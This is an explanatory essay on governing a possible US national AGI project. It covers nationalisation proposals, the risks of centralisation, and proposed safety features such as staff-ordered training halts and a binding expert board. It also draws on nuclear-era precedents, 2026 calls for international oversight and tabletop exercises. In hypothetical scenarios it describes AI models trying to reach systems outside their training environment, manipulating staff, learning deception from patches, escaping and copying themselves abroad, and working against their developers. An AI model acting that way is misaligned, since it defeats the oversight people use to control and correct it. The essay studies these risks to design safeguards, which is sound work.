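Several writers have described what a government-run AI project might look like. Most expect it to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the most capable people at essentially all economically useful mental work. They have written a lot about spying, ownership and competition with China, but few have explained who could keep a safeguard in place, or stop a training run, if a president wanted to move quickly.

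### The case for a single project

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction of a government AI project. Faster, Please!'s *AI anxiety and the 3+ confusions of Bernie Sanders* summarises his prediction that the US government would bring the leading developers and cloud companies into a voluntary consortium as AI approached general intelligence or superintelligence. One of his main reasons was that he thought private start-ups couldn't keep their model weights from Chinese spies. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* quotes Sam Altman as saying in March 2026 that it "might be better" if AGI were a government project, though he thought that unlikely for now.

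Others care more about who holds power. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and its ownership a question of sovereignty. He argues that the public can't see inside the companies, so it can't tell whether their warnings of extinction are sincere or meant to raise the share price. He wants the government to take the companies without paying their owners, and thinks it could use the Defense Production Act to do so. But the Act no longer lets the government requisition property, and the owners would be entitled to compensation.

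Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a partial version. According to Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026), which opposes the plan, the largest AI companies would pay a one-time 50% tax in shares. The government would get votes, board seats and a power to block decisions it considered bad for citizens. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, hope that public ownership would align models with democratic values instead of profit. (That Sanders is Nathan Sanders, a different person from the senator.)

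Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) warns from the left that public ownership doesn't guarantee democratic control. The warning is fair, because if the United States had nationalised Anthropic in early 2026, the company would have belonged to the administration that was trying to remove the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

### The case against, and a middle position

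Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider centralising Western AGI development in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), written for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They find it "very unclear" whether centralising would be good, but tentatively guess that it would be bad, mainly because it would concentrate power.

When several companies compete, each has the skill and motive to expose the others' misconduct, and each must sell its best models to keep its customers. A single project could reserve its best model for itself and the government. Someone could also more easily secretly train the model to be loyal to one person or faction, because fewer independent experts could catch them. A well-designed project might let many companies sell access to its models, but a government could later reverse that policy.

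In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Thierer objects mostly on grounds of innovation, favouritism and free speech. Officials would choose which companies and techniques to support, and companies would put their effort into pleasing them. He points out that the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Officials with the same power over an AI developer might stop it from withdrawing an unsafe model that they needed.

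A third group would leave the companies private and give the government power over releases. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026) notes that Altman and Dario Amodei have called for state rules and oversight without mentioning nationalisation. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, suspects them of trying to escape lawsuits and financial trouble.

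In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) explains how such a system could develop. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs and might later need its approval. Regulators could then use independent tests to decide whether to authorise the release of high-risk models. If a model failed, they could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. The developer would still design its own classifiers, and the regulator would judge whether they worked. Approving training runs matters as much as approving releases, because the model behind the Hugging Face attack was unreleased.

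### Disagreements about facts

Some of this dispute is about values, such as how much risk of dictatorship to accept to lower the risk of accidents, but much of it depends on facts that nobody knows yet.

How a single American project would affect racing depends partly on China's response. The project would end most racing between American companies, and pooling their chips might give the United States a bigger lead and more time to pause later. But China might pool its own chips or try harder to steal American weights. A president who had created the project to beat China would also find it politically harder to stop. Hadshar and Davidson think the race with China would probably intensify.

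Another question is how much haste and secrecy would add to the project's own risk. If three companies each have an independent 5% chance of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one does is about 14%. A single project with a 5% risk would be much safer, but it would lose that advantage if political pressure raised its risk to about 14%.

People also disagree about whether merging companies into a single project would improve security. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. That level is roughly what it takes to stop criminal gangs. Protection against a leading state is harder and may need government help, but the government could give that help to several companies or require them to pay for it. If it can protect three companies well enough, the security argument for merging them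 is weak. A single project would also be a more tempting target.

Finally, people disagree about how hard it is to make a very capable model safe at all. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think that developers will lose control of superhuman AI by default. They compare a US national project with a "light-touch" world of private developers and few rules:

| Risk | US national project | Light-touch regulation |
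|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | High | High |
| Misuse | Low | High |
| War | High | Medium |
| Lasting authoritarian rule or other bad lock-in | High | Medium |

The two researchers based these ratings on judgement, not measurement. They reject both options and want countries to build the means to halt dangerous AI development everywhere. Someone who considers control a fairly easy problem might prefer the national project for its lower risk of misuse, or reject it for its risk of authoritarian rule.

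### A project designed to be stopped

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes ways to make a centralised AI project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether the government should centralise AI development. It gives the most detailed plan for what would happen to local safety decisions, based on interviews with experts and on precedents from nuclear regulation, aviation and car factories. No AI project has tried the proposed features together, so the only evidence for them is that similar arrangements have worked elsewhere.

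Suppose a national AI project is training a new model. Intelligence officers report that China is weeks away from a comparable one, and the president wants the project's model working for the military by Friday. On Tuesday, a junior engineer sees the model trying to reach a computer outside its training environment.

Technical teams would report to the project's leaders, the auditors and the risk analysts at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous capabilities. They would also report each time "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms, grew by a set factor.

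Hastings-Woodhouse proposes handling urgent warnings with a copy of CRITIC, a US intelligence system that sends a message to the president and other officials at the same time. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

In the imagined emergency, the president would probably learn about the engineer's discovery on Tuesday, but he wouldn't have to act on it. Leaders who disliked the warnings could also try to change what staff had to report. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the project's board could change reporting requirements by a simple majority, because she considers that a lower-risk, reversible decision. That seems a mistake, since a missed warning may cause permanent harm.

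Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that employees who think the project is doing something unsafe could take the disagreement to a panel that must try to resolve it, not just record it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a similar process, with three reviewers who ideally come from outside the employee's chain of command. A representative could speak for the employee to keep the complaint anonymous. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants to protect whistleblowers who reasonably believe that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely, because they may be unable to prove the "substantial and specific danger" that the law on contractors requires.

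This process would be useful in the months before a crisis, but probably too slow for a crisis that lasts only days. Anonymity would offer little protection if only five people had seen the test. The project could improve the process by suspending the disputed step until the panel ruled, although people could then use complaints to delay work they simply disliked.

Any member of the technical staff could have a training run halted immediately. One designated person would carry out the request, and would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The staff member who requested the halt might then have an hour to justify it to the compliance and risk teams. If those teams found the threat credible, it would go to the board and a senior official within several more hours. The president could also order a halt, but the order would go through the same designated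 person because the data centres would have no outside connection for a remote switch.

Hastings-Woodhouse's staff halt is the feature most likely to work when time is short, because the designated engineer could stop a training run before anyone in Washington could object. But officials could pressure or replace the engineer, so the role would need legal protection. A manager could also declare the problem fixed after a quick patch, and Hastings-Woodhouse warns that such patches can teach a model to deceive. The halt applies to training runs, and it is less clear whether an engineer could stop a model that the military was already using.

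A spy could abuse the power to order a pause to sabotage the project. Hastings-Woodhouse considers letting staff only request a pause, but thinks it is safer to let them order one immediately if a model might escape quickly. Requiring senior approval for any pause longer than about an hour would limit the damage from a false alarm.

Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with binding authority. Staff would have to present a safety case to the board at several points in a model's development, including the start of training, the first internal use and any grant of new access. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular environment. Work could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. The board could approve a model for one kind of internal work and refuse it for another, so it would itself set the conditions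 for each deployment.

Hastings-Woodhouse bases the board's membership on that of the board that oversees American nuclear weapons plants, whose members need technical expertise and Senate confirmation. Unlike that board, hers could refuse approval. The president in the example couldn't have his model by Friday unless most of the experts were satisfied, and she doubts that anyone can yet write a watertight safety case for a very advanced model. She accepts that following her rules would probably mean pausing.

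A determined president could try to dismiss the members. Congress could restrict this power, but the Supreme Court has been hostile to such restrictions in recent years. He could also say that connecting the model to military networks was a strategic decision, and Hastings-Woodhouse leaves strategic decisions to political leaders. She admits there is no clear line between strategy and technical safety.

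If he ignored the board, it isn't obvious who would take him to court. The steel companies sued Truman and Anthropic sued the Pentagon, but outsiders might not know that anyone in a secret government project had broken a rule. The board would need its own right to go to Congress or a judge.

**Auditors, analysts and intelligence officers.** An audit team would check whether the project followed its rules, and a separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage. Their findings would make it harder for leaders to claim ignorance, but neither team could stop the work. Another division, separate from the people building the model, would track rivals and plan for crises. That division may matter more than the auditors in this case, because a report about China caused the rush. Several Manhattan Project scientists later thought that mistaken estimates of foreign progress had made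 them less cautious in their own work. But Hastings-Woodhouse suggests placing this division in the Defense Department, which could be the customer waiting for the model.

The board would also have to approve limits on using AI to speed up the project's own research. If AI made the work 30 times faster, overseers might need 30 times as many hours of review to keep up. Leaders who feared losing a race would want that speed, so they would push early to loosen the limits. The last feature is a laboratory to develop ways of verifying international agreements, which could give leaders an alternative to racing. The laboratory would have to finish its work before the crisis, because the president can't offer China a verified pause if the technology to verify it doesn't exist yet.

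### Letting the centre tighten but not loosen

Hastings-Woodhouse's plan would make it easy to halt work and hard to resume it. A stricter version would let a central authority tighten local conditions and later lift the restrictions it had added, but never allow more than the local decision-makers had allowed. A president could then take a model offline but couldn't order its developer to remove a safeguard.

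This rule makes sense when loosening a condition could cause permanent harm, but it wouldn't prevent every bad override. For example, it would have allowed the Commerce Department's June order against Fable and Mythos, which took useful tools away from defenders. Central restrictions would still need evidence and an expiry date.

The rule is most expensive when someone urgently needs a model for defence. Suppose attackers are shutting down water pumps in several states, at a cost of $50 million an hour. The water companies want to use a model to find the flaw in their control software, but the model's developer blocks such searches for their accounts and needs 12 hours to review an exception, a delay that would cost $600 million.

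Now suppose that lifting the block at once would add a 1 in 1,000 chance of a much worse disaster, which the review would have prevented. Waiting is worthwhile only if that disaster would cost more than $600 billion. A leaked flaw in some pump software would cost far less, so the companies should get the model immediately. Waiting might be worthwhile if the model could escape human control, because that might cost far more.

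Under a tighten-only rule, the developer could still agree to an official's request within minutes, but officials couldn't force it to. The rule does the most damage when the developer's staff are slow, mistaken or unreachable. The developer could reduce this problem by preparing something like the Navy's "battle short" setting. For example, it could test a version for water companies and agree that a government official can switch it on for 48 hours. The official would then be using a local condition instead of overriding one. For an emergency nobody had prepared for, the law could require both an official and the developer's safety chief to agree, and exclude help with biological weapons altogether.

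Leaders could also evade the rule without formally breaking it. They might copy the weights into a new deployment with no safety conditions yet, or replace the safety staff with more agreeable people. To prevent this, a law would need to set minimum conditions for every new deployment and make it hard to dismiss the people who set any additional ones.

### The 1946 plan for international ownership

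An American law can't stop another country from building the same model. The United States faced a similar problem in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired a committee on international control, and David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, led its consultants. J. Robert Oppenheimer was probably the most influential consultant.

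The consultants didn't think inspection would be enough. If each country ran its own uranium and plutonium plants, every government would suspect the others of preparing to make bombs. An agency that only policed the plants would also struggle to attract good scientists, and would soon know less than the people it inspected.

The Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have created an international Atomic Development Authority to control uranium and thorium mines and run the dangerous plants itself. Countries could do safer work, such as research with small reactors, under licence. The authority would spread its plants around the world. If a country seized the ones on its territory, the seizure would warn other countries and give them time to respond.

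The authority would have had plenty of local knowledge, because its own engineers would have worked at the dangerous sites. But it would have been responsible for both production and safety, a combination that later caused trouble at the US Atomic Energy Commission.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added punishments for violators and insisted that no country could veto them. The United States would keep its bombs until the control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy the bombs first, and it didn't want to give up its veto or open its territory to an authority it expected the Americans to dominate. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American proposal by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the proposal went no further.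 The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Historians disagree about whether the plan would have succeeded without Baruch's changes. It probably would have failed anyway, because Stalin already had an urgent bomb programme. Each side was asking the other to accept a period of weakness, and neither trusted the other to keep its promises afterwards.

### Verification by the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has a much narrower job. Countries and companies run their own nuclear plants. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons let the agency check that they aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors measure the material, take samples and install cameras and seals.

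Safety at nuclear plants remains mostly a national duty. The International Atomic Energy Agency publishes safety standards and sends experts when a country invites them, but it can't order a shutdown. Its staff have been continuously present at Ukraine's Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia plant since September 2022, where they can report shelling and power cuts but have no authority over the people running the reactors.

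Checking AI would be harder in one way. Enriching uranium leaves physical evidence, but Hastings-Woodhouse notes that permitted and forbidden computations leave no such traces in a data centre. Belfield describes a partial solution, in which an auditor sends coded challenges to random chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, but the auditor can't tell what it is computing.

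Many stages of the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Inspectors might therefore be able to track most of the world's advanced chips, but they couldn't tell from this whether a bank's classifier was working or whether an army had removed a safeguard.

### Allied projects and the calls of 2026

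Belfield combines the two nuclear models. An international AI agency would monitor national regulators, and only countries that followed its rules could import the most advanced chips. The United States and its allies might also train the largest models together in well-guarded facilities, with companies as partners. This would put the most dangerous work in one place, as the Acheson-Lilienthal plan proposed, but an alliance would control it instead of the whole world.

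Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes an alliance modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The United States would run the project from day to day, and other members would have real influence over a few decisions. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* presents Intelsat as evidence that countries can jointly build a strategically important technology. Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001, after competition increased and the Cold War ended. Intelsat is better evidence about sharing ownership than about safety, because a communications satellite can't escape its operators' control or help someone design a virus.

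The alliance's effect on safety depends on which decisions the allies share. If they voted on when to train the next model but not on its uses, an American president could still loosen the conditions on those uses without their agreement. It would be better to give the allies a vote on removing any condition that protects against a global catastrophe, and leave ordinary classifier settings to the staff. Forethought also suggests that an international project might restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, especially the ability to do AI research, while others developed useful ones such as forecasting. That would leave more decisions with local people, but nobody knows whether developers can reliably separate the dangerous capabilities from the useful ones.

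The leaders who called for control of frontier models in 2026 wanted much less than joint ownership. President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway published the call on 21 September, and 22 leaders endorsed it. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), they want mandatory testing before deployment, independent evaluators with enough access, and shared reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, help verify them and bring governments together when models cross capability thresholds. The call isn't binding and doesn't specify the thresholds.

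Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the institution to the IAEA. The comparison fits, because the proposed body would carry out checks and convene meetings but wouldn't run a developer. Companies and national governments would still set most deployment conditions. The body would also be slow in a crisis, since an escaped model could copy itself to other countries before their ministers had agreed to meet.

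On 23 November, UN secretary-general António Guterres told a summit in Barbados that countries should create a framework for managing AI risks by next year, with independent oversight (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*). WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that he also wanted countries to share comparable assessments without assuming one model for everyone, and to become better at testing AI in their own conditions. For example, a hospital in Kenya might find faults in a medical AI model that its developer's tests in California had missed.

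The United States and China didn't endorse the September call. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that President Trump told the UN his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The leading country has refused first this time, unlike in 1946, when it offered to share control and its main rival refused. Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου* notes that the governments pushing hardest for oversight mostly use AI rather than host the companies that build it. They can see what models do in their own countries but have little say over training.

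According to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, President Emmanuel Macron of France wants developers to accept the principles of the Paris Call, a separate declaration, before they can sell in participating markets. Other countries could use this condition to influence commercial deployments without American consent, but it would do little about a model that the American government kept for its own use.

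### What tabletop exercises have shown

In a tabletop exercise, people play officials, executives and sometimes AI systems, and talk through an imagined crisis. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising. Players often made international agreements, but these tended to be fragile, and races between countries and companies made the situation more dangerous. The evidence was the organisers' experience of running the games. They didn't compare groups with different rules about who was in charge.

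The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran about 25 exercises before publishing its scenario *AI 2027* (2025). In the story, safety researchers find signs that their company's best model is working against them. A committee of executives and officials must decide whether to stop using it while China is only months behind. In one ending the committee votes six to four to continue, and in the other it chooses to slow down. The writers found both endings plausible, so they evidently couldn't predict from the exercises how such a committee would vote.

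In another exercise, RAND asked players to act as the president's senior security advisers after a wave of cyberattacks that might have come from rogue AI. Their response depended heavily on whom or what they blamed for the attacks. Because the players all played White House officials, the game couldn't show whether a company would have acted first or ignored its instructions.

Exercises like these can't prove much about a real emergency. The organisers decide how fast the AI improves and whether it is really dangerous. The players are often people who already worry about AI, and they won't lose an election or a war if they choose caution. The number of games is also small. If a committee chose speed in eight out of ten games, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%, even if the games were perfectly realistic.

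Crisis games are useful for finding gaps in a plan. The economist Thomas Schelling, who helped run them during the Cold War, valued them because nobody can list the things that would never occur to him. A game might reveal that two officials both think they have the authority to restart a training run, or that the only person who can stop one can't be reached during a flight.

Drills with real equipment could show more. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the State Department practises sending emergency messages in less than ten minutes. An AI project could similarly have a junior engineer stop a real training run without warning, and measure how long it took. It could then test whether the designated person would still carry out the halt if a senior official phoned and told him to wait.
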